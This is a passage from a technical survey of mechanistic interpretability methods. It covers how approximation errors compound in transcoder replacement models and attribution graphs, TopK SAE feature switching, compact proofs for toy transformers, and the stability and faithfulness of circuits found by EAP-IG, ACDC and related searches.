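The first three rows are upper limits that hold whatever directions the errors take. The total error reaches them only if each new error points the same way as the error already there, which can happen when an approximation is biased, like a ReLU SAE that shrinks its coefficients. The last two rows apply when the errors are random and unrelated to one another. The squares of their sizes then add up, so with g = 1 the total is 0.05 × √24. This is a typical size, so some inputs will have larger errors.

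When g = 1, layers pass an error along unchanged, as the residual stream does when no later head or MLP reacts to it. The value of g is above 1 if later layers amplify the error and below 1 if they partly correct it. With g = 0.9, the total error cannot exceed 0.5, however deep the network is.

A real network amplifies errors in some directions far more than in others, so g varies, and a limit based on the largest possible g may be far above the typical error. Some steps also have cutoffs, where a tiny error can make the output jump.

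### Replacing every MLP at once

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of approximations that Anthropic developed to explain why a model gave a particular answer. Anthropic applied it to a small 18-layer research model and to the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The chain starts with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitation of that layer's MLP and of every later one. If aⱼ lists how active the features at layer j are, the imitation of the MLP at layer m is

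ŷₘ = W₁,ₘ a₁ + W₂,ₘ a₂ + … + Wₘ,ₘ aₘ

where the columns of Wⱼ,ₘ are the directions that layer j's features write at layer m.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the chains of features that a researcher has to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders give a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while cross-layer transcoders need only features at layer 1. But the original model may work in repeated steps, with Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and a researcher would not see this in the shorter path.

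The *replacement model* is the original model with these imitations in place of all its MLPs. For the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its reconstruction error averages about 11.5%. Yet the replacement model's top prediction matches the original's on only half of the test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

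The 11.5% reconstruction error comes from comparing each imitation with its MLP when both receive the original model's activations. The share of matching predictions is measured in the replacement model, where the imitations receive activations that earlier imitations have distorted and that differ from anything in their training data. The reconstruction error therefore measures r in the recursion, while the share of matching predictions also depends on g.

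### Error nodes

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* that matches the original model exactly. They record the difference between each MLP's output and its imitation at every token, then add it back as a constant called an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes, which an *attribution graph* shows as edges.

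The exact match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error node supplies whatever they miss. Suppose an MLP outputs 10 and the features account for 8, so the error node is 2. A transcoder that accounted for nothing would match just as exactly, with an error node of 10. The match also fails once something earlier in the network changes. If the MLP's output rises to 15 and the features' share to 12, the local replacement model gives 14, because the error node is still 2.

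Error nodes have no incoming edges, so researchers can't trace back past them. In one case, a user asks in scrambled spelling for a macro that steals passwords, and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so researchers can't tell what led to the refusal.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. *Completeness* is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens, with more weight on the nodes that affect the output most. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that a researcher can trace all the way back to the prompt without ending at an error node. Ameisen and colleagues give these scores for one example prompt:

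| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary, one per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost the same, but the replacement scores are far apart because a path fails if any of its steps leads to an error node. If a share c of the influence survives each step, about cᵏ survives k steps. On another example prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. With those lengths, the formula predicts replacement scores of about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual scores. This suggests that the cross-layer transcoder scores higher mainly because its paths are shorter, not because each step is more complete.

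A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues make a further approximation by keeping only the most influential nodes. For a prompt about an acronym, completeness falls from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. A person then labels the features and groups similar ones together, which adds more errors. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled addition features from examples of text alone, they labelled one as representing any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

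Freezing the attention patterns hides a different part of the computation. In one example, the model answers "B" when asked when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces this answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model selected 1945 as the right option, because that step happens in the attention heads. The graph also leaves out inactive features, although a model may answer a question partly because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features.

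### Errors that grow from layer to layer

Ameisen and colleagues check a graph by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. On 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. Some of this agreement is built in, because they freeze the attention patterns during these tests. This almost guarantees that a feature's direct effect on the next one will appear, so only the effects further along test the graph. In the case studies, they also tried several ranges of layers for each change and reported the one with the largest effect.

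A broader test compared how activations in the original model and the local replacement model responded to the same change. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Agreement then worsened with each layer. The directions of the responses diverged gradually, but their sizes could become very different. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they reconstruct activations better.

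Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing the normalisation causes the sizes. In the original model, a change that lengthens the residual stream also raises the number the model divides by, which limits the effect. With that number frozen, the effect can keep growing. If they are right, better features would not solve the problem, because they only reduce r, while freezing the normalisation raises g.

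The comparison with ordinary transcoders also shows why testing a single step can mislead. One layer after the change, ordinary transcoders had lower squared error than cross-layer transcoders, but the error of the largest ordinary transcoders grew slightly faster over the following layers. These tests are direct evidence that errors compound in a method researchers use. They also suggest that attribution graphs are more reliable for effects a few layers away than for effects that pass through many layers.

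### When a small change switches features

An attribution graph includes only the features that were active before the researcher changed anything. Li tested whether this is a safe simplification for TopK SAEs on small Pythia language models. For two consecutive layers, the standard graph predicts how much changing a feature in the first layer will move each feature's score in the second, and applies these predictions only to features that were already active. But a TopK SAE keeps only the k highest scores, so a small change can deactivate one feature and activate another.

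On five pairs of public SAEs, zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer selected in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted, on average, for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the coefficients. Reducing a feature's coefficient by a tenth changed the selection in only 19% to 25% of cases.

Li's alternative, the *margin graph*, adds the predicted change to every feature's score and then picks the top k again. On one pair from Pythia-70M, this cut the median error in the predicted coefficients from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as predicting no change. Most of the gain came from reselecting the top k. When Li updated every score but kept the old cutoff, the median error over three sizes of change was 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph.

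ReLU SAEs have much less of this problem, because a newly active feature's coefficient starts at zero instead of jumping to the cutoff. On a ReLU pair, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. Circuit tracing uses JumpReLU features, which do jump at their thresholds, but Li did not measure JumpReLU SAEs.

The margin graph's better coefficients gave worse predictions of the model's behaviour. Li inserted each graph's predicted coefficients into Pythia-70M and measured the effect on subject–verb agreement. The average error in predicting the change in logit difference was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard graph. Predicting no change would have given an error of 0.237. This test covers only one task and one pair of SAEs, but the reason for the result applies more generally.

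A small change to an activation can completely change both an SAE's reconstruction and its residual, which is the activation minus the reconstruction. Suppose a TopK SAE with k = 1 has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the activation is (10, 9.9), the SAE selects the first feature, so the reconstruction is (10, 0) and the residual is (0, 9.9). If an intervention then moves the activation to (10, 10.1), the SAE selects the second feature, so the reconstruction becomes (0, 10.1) and the residual becomes (10, 0).

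Li's test added the residual from before the intervention to the reconstruction from the predicted coefficients. In the example, the margin graph correctly predicts the switch, but adding the old residual gives (0, 10.1) + (0, 9.9) = (0, 20), which is far from the true activation. The standard graph misses the switch and gives (10, 0) + (0, 9.9) = (10, 9.9), which is almost right because its error about the features cancels the error of keeping the old residual. In the real TopK SAEs, the features that entered or left typically changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation changed, and a change in the residual cancelled the excess.

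The same problem makes longer chains inaccurate. Li predicted the features at a third layer by first predicting those at the second and converting them back into an activation. The error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. When Li carried the predicted change through both layers as a change in the residual stream, without converting it into features halfway, the error was only 0.053. Researchers who chain predictions should therefore convert to features only at the end.

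The margin graph also loses its advantage when the change is large. When Li zeroed all 16 active features at once on the same pair, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631. Someone who only wants to know the effect of a particular intervention can run the model again, which gives the exact answer. For 48 interventions on a data-centre GPU, this took 2.9 milliseconds, compared with 10.3 for the margin graph.

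Making one step more accurate can also fail to help if the error it removes was harmless. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added more terms to their neuron-based replacement for an MLP, it reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately, but the model's predictions did not improve. Later layers respond strongly to some errors and hardly at all to others, so the total size of an error poorly predicts its effect on the model's output.

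### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

These experiments measure errors on particular inputs, but a proof has to bound the errors on every input, which requires knowing how they combine. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used explanations of how toy networks work to shorten proofs of the networks' accuracy.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" trains 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLPs. Their average accuracy is 99.92%, measured by running them on all 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million. This exhaustive check counts as a proof, but its length grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

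In these models, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight relative to the others by about 3.4, so in a sequence with 50, 49 and two much smaller numbers, 50 gets about 77% of the attention. The order of the numbers and the path that bypasses the head have little effect.

The first shortcut uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. Mixing several smaller numbers cannot push the output further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone, so Gross and colleagues check only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). They also assume the worst order for each combination instead of checking every order. The proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than running every sequence, and it still guarantees at least 95.3%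 accuracy.

Shorter proofs skip even these combinations. They treat parts of the model separately and assume the worst case for each, but these worst cases may not be able to occur together. For example, if one part of the model adds 5 to a score when the largest number is even and subtracts 5 when it is odd, and another part does the reverse, the sum is always 0, but the two minimums add up to −10. Gross and colleagues close some of this gap by moving the shared pattern from one part into the other before they take the minimums. Without this step, the guarantee in the third row of the table falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

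| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences of at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Consider parts of the model separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also reduce the attention scores to their main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Also bound the leftover attention errors matrix by matrix | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The last three proofs need about the same amount of computation because much of it goes to checking the part of the model that copies numbers, and none of the three has a shortcut for that part. Across all 102 proof strategies tried, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees.

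Gross and colleagues also estimated how many free parameters each proof leaves unexplained. Running every sequence leaves about 2³⁰, checking three different numbers leaves 2¹⁴, and the shorter proofs leave 2¹² or 2¹³, so the shorter proofs do rely on more of the explanation. Proofs based on a single pattern also tended to give stronger guarantees when that pattern accounted for more of a model's attention scores.

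### Structureless errors

The drop from 67.5% to 31.6% comes from the part of the attention scores that the explanation leaves out. The scores are the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, and what was left looked like noise. In the model they examined most closely, multiplying the leftover matrices together shows that the noise changes the difference between any two numbers' scores by less than 1.85. On the same scale, raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7, so the noise does little harm.

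But multiplying the matrices is one of the computationally heavy steps they wanted to avoid, so they looked for ways to bound the noise from the four matrices separately. A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. For the four leftover matrices, these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Their product, multiplied by √2 because the proof compares two scores, gives a limit of about 43. A quicker method uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and gives a limit of 2,732.

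A limit of 43 doesn't rule out that noise makes the head prefer a number to one that is 6 larger. The limit of 2,732 is useless, since the scores of 0 and 63 are only about 440 apart. Gross and colleagues found a cleverer method that lowers the limit to 5.67, but it still requires multiplying some of the matrices. When they extended the same idea to avoid all the multiplications, the limit rose to 97.

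These limits are so loose because they assume that each matrix lengthens exactly the direction that the previous one produced. The real matrices don't line up this way, but nobody has a short argument that rules it out. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise and identify it as a key obstacle to short proofs. They speculate that many networks have no short explanation, understandable to a person, for why errors stay small. One option they suggest is to settle for estimates of typical behavior instead of worst-case guarantees.

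In this study, only the bounds on the errors compounded, while the errors stayed small. A useless bound is therefore not evidence that a model or an explanation is wrong, but it gives researchers no guarantee that the errors stay small on untested inputs. In the perturbation tests in *Circuit Tracing*, by contrast, the measured errors grew.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to another small network, a transformer with an MLP, which adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 50 + 20 gives 11. The paper found that the network's neurons together approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. A check of every input put the relative error of this description between 0.03 and 0.05, depending on which of the model's four main frequencies was examined. The fast proof could only guarantee upper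 bounds of 0.48 to 0.70, because it adds up the largest possible error for every rectangle, although rectangles that are too large in one place partly make up for gaps in another.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that combine two reorderings of five items into one. Its proof builds an idealised network from its explanation of how they work, then checks whether the right answer's lead is too large for the differences between the idealised network and the real one to overturn. The proof ran three times faster than testing every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Neither of the two explanations in earlier papers was enough to produce a useful guarantee faster than testing every input.

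### Finding the approximation responsible

Someone who has built a chain of approximations can test how its errors combine by swapping one approximation at a time into the original model, keeping everything else exact, and measuring how much the output changes. They can then swap in all the approximations together and compare the combined error with the separate ones. For a model with 24 replaced layers, this takes 25 runs per prompt, plus one run of the original.

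When small errors don't interact, their signed effects on a measure such as the logit difference add up. If the combined change is much larger than this sum, some approximations are making others worse. For example, a transcoder may work well on the original activations but badly on distorted ones. One can check this by comparing each transcoder's error on the original activations with its error inside the chain. Replacing layers with transcoders cumulatively, from first to last, shows where the error starts to grow.

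When changes to a model's predictions are small, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. If two approximations each cause a divergence of 0.01, together they cause about 0.04 when they push the predictions in the same direction, and about 0.02 when their effects are unrelated. A combined divergence above the sum of the separate ones therefore doesn't by itself show that the approximations interact.

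The reverse test starts with every approximation in place and restores one exact part at a time. It can reveal errors that cancel, as in the example of the SAE with two features. The two approximations in that example are that the standard graph keeps the old selection of features and the test keeps the old residual.

| Selection of features | Residual | Resulting activation | Size of the error |
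|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | (10, 10.1) | 0 |
| New | Old | (0, 20) | 14.1 |
| Old | New | (20, 0) | 14.2 |
| Old | Old | (10, 9.9) | 0.2 |

The two approximations each look very damaging when tested alone, but together they do almost no damage. Correcting only one would make the result much worse, so a researcher has to correct both or neither. In a longer chain, finding every such pair requires testing the pairs directly. For 24 layers this takes 276 more runs per prompt, which is practical, while testing every combination of layers would take about 16.8 million runs.

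## How much the answer changes with the data and settings

Researchers can test an interpretability result without knowing the right answer by repeating the analysis on slightly different data or with different settings. If a circuit found this way changes a lot between runs, a single run is weak evidence that any particular edge belongs in it. A circuit that stays the same may still be wrong, since a search that returned the same edges regardless of the task would also pass this test.

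### Measuring stability

The bootstrap is a standard way to imitate collecting new data. From a dataset of 1,000 inputs, a researcher draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so some inputs appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The researcher repeats the whole search on each of many such resamples and compares every pair of resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 16 edges that share 12 have 20 different edges between them, so their index is 12/20 = 0.6.

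The index is lower than the share of edges that two circuits of equal size have in common, unless they match completely or not at all. Those two circuits share three quarters of their edges, and they would need to share about eight ninths to reach 0.8. The index also depends on the circuits' sizes. A 10-edge circuit that lies wholly inside a 100-edge one scores only 0.1, while two circuits that each contain a random 90% of a network's edges score about 0.82.

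The bootstrap takes little extra compute for methods such as EAP-IG, which score every edge on every input and then average the scores. A researcher can store the scores for each input, so each resample needs only a new average and a new selection of edges. ACDC has to run again in full for each resample.

### Resampled circuits

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) first measures how much an edge's effect varies between inputs in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation was often about half the mean with exact patching, and often larger than the mean with EAP's gradient estimates.

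Averaging over many inputs reduces this variation, so it need not make a circuit unstable. Suppose an edge has a mean effect of 0.100 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 100 inputs, the standard error of its average is 0.005. The circuit can still change when edges are nearly tied at the cutoff. If a second edge has the same standard deviation and a true mean of 0.098, and the two vary independently, a sample of 100 inputs will rank them wrongly about 39% of the time. With 10,000 inputs, this happens less than once in 400 samples. Gradient estimates can double the standard deviation, in which case a researcher needs four times as many inputs for the same precision.

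Data from image models fit this account. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, a 2026 paper on vision transformers, the overlap between circuits from repeated runs rises steadily with the number of images.

Méloux and colleagues then ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap resamples for each of eight combinations of model and task. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement (SVA). The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. They also repeated the search on newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. In the table, "overlap" is the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits, and "error" is the share of inputs on which a circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

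| Model and task | Overlap, bootstrap | Error, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Error, new datasets | Overlap, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Llama Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Llama, IOI | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Llama Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
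| Llama, SVA | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | – |
| Llama Instruct, SVA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 | – |
| GPT-2 small, SVA | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.06 | – |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.799 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Of their eight combinations, only GPT-2 small on SVA passes, and the search there returned a circuit with a single edge.

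They suggest that resampling changes the specific edges while the general mechanism survives changes of wording, but the table doesn't establish this. A bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new data, so the two should give similar overlaps when the datasets are the same size. Instead, the overlap for Llama on IOI rises from 0.39 to 0.86, and the error falls from 0.66 to 0.15. The experiments must have differed in something besides how the data were drawn.

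The errors also make it harder to compare models. On IOI, Llama's circuits overlap less than GPT-2 small's, which Méloux and colleagues take as a sign that the methods scale badly. But Llama's bootstrap circuits give a different answer from the model on about two thirds of the inputs, so the low overlap may only mean that the search isn't finding a working circuit and goes wrong in a different way each time.

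### Small circuits and low overlaps

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the settings, such as the gradient method, the way of averaging scores and the substitute activations. With some settings, the circuit found in Llama Instruct overlapped little with the median circuit of the set. The lowest overlap was 0.086 on Greater-Than and 0.071 on IOI.

These circuits had between 3 and 33 edges, so a single edge changes the index a lot. The 0.071 comes from a 9-edge circuit and a 6-edge circuit that share one of their 14 distinct edges. If they had shared two, the index would have been 2/13, or 0.154. Every IOI circuit in this comparison, including these two, also performs badly, giving a different answer from the model on at least 69% of inputs.

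The overlap is even lower for the original Llama model on IOI, with a Jaccard index of 0.016. The median circuit has 7 edges, all of which are among the other circuit's 448, so the index is 7/448. Dividing the number of shared edges by the size of the smaller circuit would give 1 instead, so that figure is worth reporting alongside the Jaccard index whenever the sizes differ.

GPT-2 small on IOI is a fairer test, because its circuits give the same answer as the model on 86% to 90% of inputs. Several settings produced the same 20-edge circuit. Plain EAP chose 12 edges, nine of them from that circuit. But a version of EAP-IG that interpolates between activations instead of inputs chose five edges, only one of which was in the 20-edge circuit, yet the two circuits had almost the same error. The instability therefore occurs in at least some cases where the circuits work, but it is much less widespread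 than the lowest figures suggest.

In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits. Only four edges appear in more than 80% of the circuits, but all 330 draw their edges from the same set of 464, which is 1.4% of the network's edges. The searches find roughly the same region of the network but keep different edges within it.

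### Better scores, and different phrasings

Wu and colleagues, who developed CEAP, replied in June 2026 that different kinds of instability have different causes. They attribute part of the instability under resampling to EAP-IG's scores. They drew four samples of 1,000 sentences from a pool of about 10,000, ran both methods on each sample and compared the resulting circuits. They did this for three tasks in four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. Both methods used 200 interpolation steps, so EAP-IG's usual five steps don't explain the difference.

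A better score does not help when the model uses different circuits for different sentences. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 subject-verb agreement sentences built from about 15 patterns and found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each sentence. The patterns fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

For example, "The senators like to watch television shows and" needs a plural verb to agree with "senators", while "The teachers the parent" needs a singular verb to agree with "parent". The circuits for these two sentences have a Jaccard index of 0.126. On the second sentence, the full model gives the right form of the verb 0.120 more probability than the wrong form, but the first sentence's circuit gives the right form 0.224 less probability than the wrong form.

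Wu and colleagues describe this as the circuit pushing the model in the opposite direction, but a simpler reading is that the circuit transmits nothing useful. Every edge outside the circuit carries activations from the altered sentence, "The teachers the parents", so such a circuit would reproduce the model's preference for that sentence, which should be a plural verb. The position of the noun may also explain the two groups. When the noun is the last word, its number is already available at the position where the model predicts the verb. When the noun comes earlier, attention heads have to move that information to the last position.

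The near-zero overlap between groups and the average of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues report for paraphrases can both be right, for two reasons. The paraphrase average leaves out SVA, the task with the two clearly separated groups. Méloux and colleagues also compare circuits for whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compare circuits for single sentences.

Averaging scores over a dataset can hide the fact that different sentences use different circuits. Suppose half the sentences use one set of 100 edges and the other half use 100 entirely different edges. A search that keeps the 100 edges with the highest average scores might keep 50 from each set. A second dataset with the same mixture would give nearly the same 100 edges, so the overlap would be close to 1, even though no individual sentence uses that circuit. To detect this, a researcher has to run the search separately for each phrasing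 and compare the overlap between phrasings with the overlap within each one.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in endless ways. This would follow if new phrasings kept requiring new circuits. But in their subject-verb agreement (SVA) results, many patterns share a circuit, and nobody knows how quickly the number of circuits grows with the number of phrasings.

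They also tested whether sparser models avoid the problem, using small code-writing transformers trained to have mostly zero weights. On a task about closing quotation marks, circuits for different code patterns overlapped by 0.31 on average in a sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model of similar quality. All these circuits reproduced their model's behaviour almost perfectly, so poor circuits can't explain the low overlap here.

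Some of the variation reflects how the model works. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, sorted addition problems for Gemma-2-2B into 64 types by the number of digits in each number. Sun compared the rankings of all the edge scores instead of selecting edges and computing a Jaccard index, which avoids near ties at a cutoff. The types fell into about five families, and problems with a longer first number used different edges from those with a longer second number. Swapping the two lengths also changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20%. Averaging over all the addition problems as if they were one task would therefore mix several circuits. A weakness of comparing rankings is that most of the model's 79,000 edges hardly matter to the task, but their order still counts towards the correlation.

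### Extreme scores on single inputs

A circuit can be faithful on average but very unfaithful on particular inputs. Wu and colleagues measure how far faithfulness is from 1 as |1 − Q_C/Q_M|, so 0 is the best score. Q_M is the change in the output measure between the altered and original inputs in the full model, and Q_C is the same change in the circuit. In one set of subject-verb agreement (SVA) sentences, most circuits scored close to 0, but one scored about 20. On the same sentence, a circuit of 31 edges scored 0.267, while some larger circuits scored around 80.

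Much of this comes from the denominator, Q_M. If the circuit's value differs from Q_M by 0.02, the score is 0.05 when Q_M is 0.4 but 20 when Q_M is 0.001. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores mostly occur where Q_M is close to zero, and that the absolute gap between circuit and model tends to be smaller on those sentences.

They call this kind of variation largely benign. That is reasonable for someone who wants to reproduce the size of the model's outputs, but less reassuring for someone who cares which answer the model gives, because a small gap can change the answer when the model is nearly undecided. The circuits for these sentences are also relatively less complete, because importance is spread over more edges and a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of it.

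Small denominators also affect averages. Suppose the logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1 in the full model, and 3 and 0.5 in the circuit. Adding the differences before dividing gives 3.5/4.1, so the circuit recovers 85%. Dividing for each sentence first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wu and colleagues recommend adding first, as Wang and colleagues did for the original IOI circuit. Errors in opposite directions then cancel, so a researcher should also report how much the scores vary between inputs.

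### What the faithfulness test removes

The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their IOI circuit also depends on how they removed the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then kept the IOI circuit fixed and changed the test:

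- Removing edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. When they also respected the token positions in Wang and colleagues' description, which is the closest match to the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100%.
- Using activations from another sentence instead of averages lowered the score.
- Removing components at every token position, instead of only at those outside the circuit's description, lowered it.
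- Computing the averages from more sentences raised it.

The score was also higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. Miller and colleagues point out that if the original researchers had seen scores over 100% or below 0%, they might have chosen different edges.

Often no single choice of substitute activation is correct, because different substitutes test different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's activation with zero destroys that information, so the circuit needs the edge under that test, but replacing it with the activation from another input changes nothing, so the edge can be left out.

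This also explains why ACDC did much better with zero ablation than with altered inputs on the transformers compiled by tracr. The "correct" circuits in those tests were the ones needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues redefined them to match altered inputs, ACDC and both of its competitors recovered them perfectly.

For IOI, replacing activations with zeros suits a researcher who wants to include the mechanism by which the model decides to output a name at all. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences keeps that mechanism running and isolates the choice between names. Likewise, Niels and Iván note in a LessWrong post that if any part of a network has a constant, non-zero output, a circuit that omits it can score very badly with zeros and very well with activations from other inputs.

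The level of detail can change a score even more. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared two tests on circuits for copying a sequence. The looser test keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the circuit, while the stricter one keeps only the edges the search selected. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher on the looser test. For IOI, Miller and colleagues found that moving from components to edges raised the score instead, so a reader can't correct for the choice by subtracting a fixed amount.

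### Varying everything at once

Mahale (2026) asked in *Explanation Multiplicity* whether a company could use circuits as evidence of how its AI system works, for example in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. Mahale tested 15,840 combinations of published settings for IOI in GPT-2 small, varying the search method, the substitute activations, the altered sentences, the faithfulness metric, the threshold and the sample of prompts. Just under half, 7,561, produced a circuit.

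A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour happens and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The behaviour was mainly in early layers in about 48% of the circuits and in late layers in 44%. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

That 4% is partly due to differences in circuit size. A third of the circuits had 10 edges and over a quarter had 10,000, and the overlap between a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can be at most 0.001. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored the number of components, the statements disagreed 27% of the time, against 38% for random circuits of the same sizes. The 27% is an average across sizes. No pairs disagreed at 5,000 or more edges, but between 34% and 58% did at each size up to 2,000 edges.

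Many of the small circuits also fail at the task. Accuracy rises with circuit size, from 51% (about what guessing between the two names would give) to 95%. The failing circuits survived because of the choice of metric. More than half of the surviving circuits came from "comprehensiveness", which usually measures how much damage removing the circuit does, and which rejected almost nothing. A metric based on whether the circuit can do the task alone rejected 78%. Some of the disagreement arises because the first metric favours edges whose removal disables the behaviour, while the second favours edges that reproduce it.

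Holding the metric constant reduced disagreement from 73% to 59%, more than holding any other single setting constant. The metric explained little of the variation in circuit size, most of which came from how the substitute activations and the altered sentences combined. Two laboratories that agreed on a metric could therefore still report circuits of very different sizes. Mahale's study covers one model and one task, and how much the figures would change for others is unknown.

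### Different edges, same behaviour

Two circuits with little overlap may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by outputting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The prompts differed only in how often their tokens appeared in the training data.

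Circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but the models did not seem to copy rare tokens in a special way. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on the other groups of tokens, the edges that seemed specific to one group helped there too. In all but the smallest model, the edges common to most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In these transformers, the circuits differed in both structure and behaviour.

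Running each circuit on the other's data is therefore a better test of whether two circuits are equivalent than counting their shared edges. It separates the copying circuits, which work on one another's inputs, from the two SVA circuits above, which failed to transfer. Mahale objects that circuits in the IOI study were not interchangeable, because they got different sentences right and agreed barely more often than chance. But many of those circuits were close to guessing, and guesses would not be expected to agree more often than chance. Choosing among several working circuits that fit equally well is a separate problem.

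Researchers can also report how often each edge appears instead of publishing a single circuit. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, pruned attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B with nine pairs of thresholds and kept only the edges that survived all nine. The nine versions had an average overlap of 0.33 to 0.35. Parekh chose thresholds that would prune different parts of the graph, so ordinary thresholds might produce more overlap. Patching the components of the surviving circuit had 57% of the effect of patching every component kept in any version, compared with 20% for the same number of random components. This added about 5% to the running time. *Certified Circuits*, another 2026 paper, attaches a guarantee to the components it keeps.

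Keeping only the edges that appear in every run of the search can break a circuit that contains backups. Suppose either of two edges is enough, and each run keeps one of them at random. Each edge then appears in about half the runs, so the consensus circuit contains neither. The researcher can detect this by measuring the consensus circuit's faithfulness, and can find the cause by recording which edges appear together, since every run contains exactly one of the two.

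## Testing a result against random networks and rival explanations

A stable result can still be an artefact of the method, or one of many explanations that fit the network equally well. A researcher can check for artefacts by running the same analysis on a network that has learned nothing. Checking for rival explanations requires searching for others that pass the same tests.

### The dead salmon

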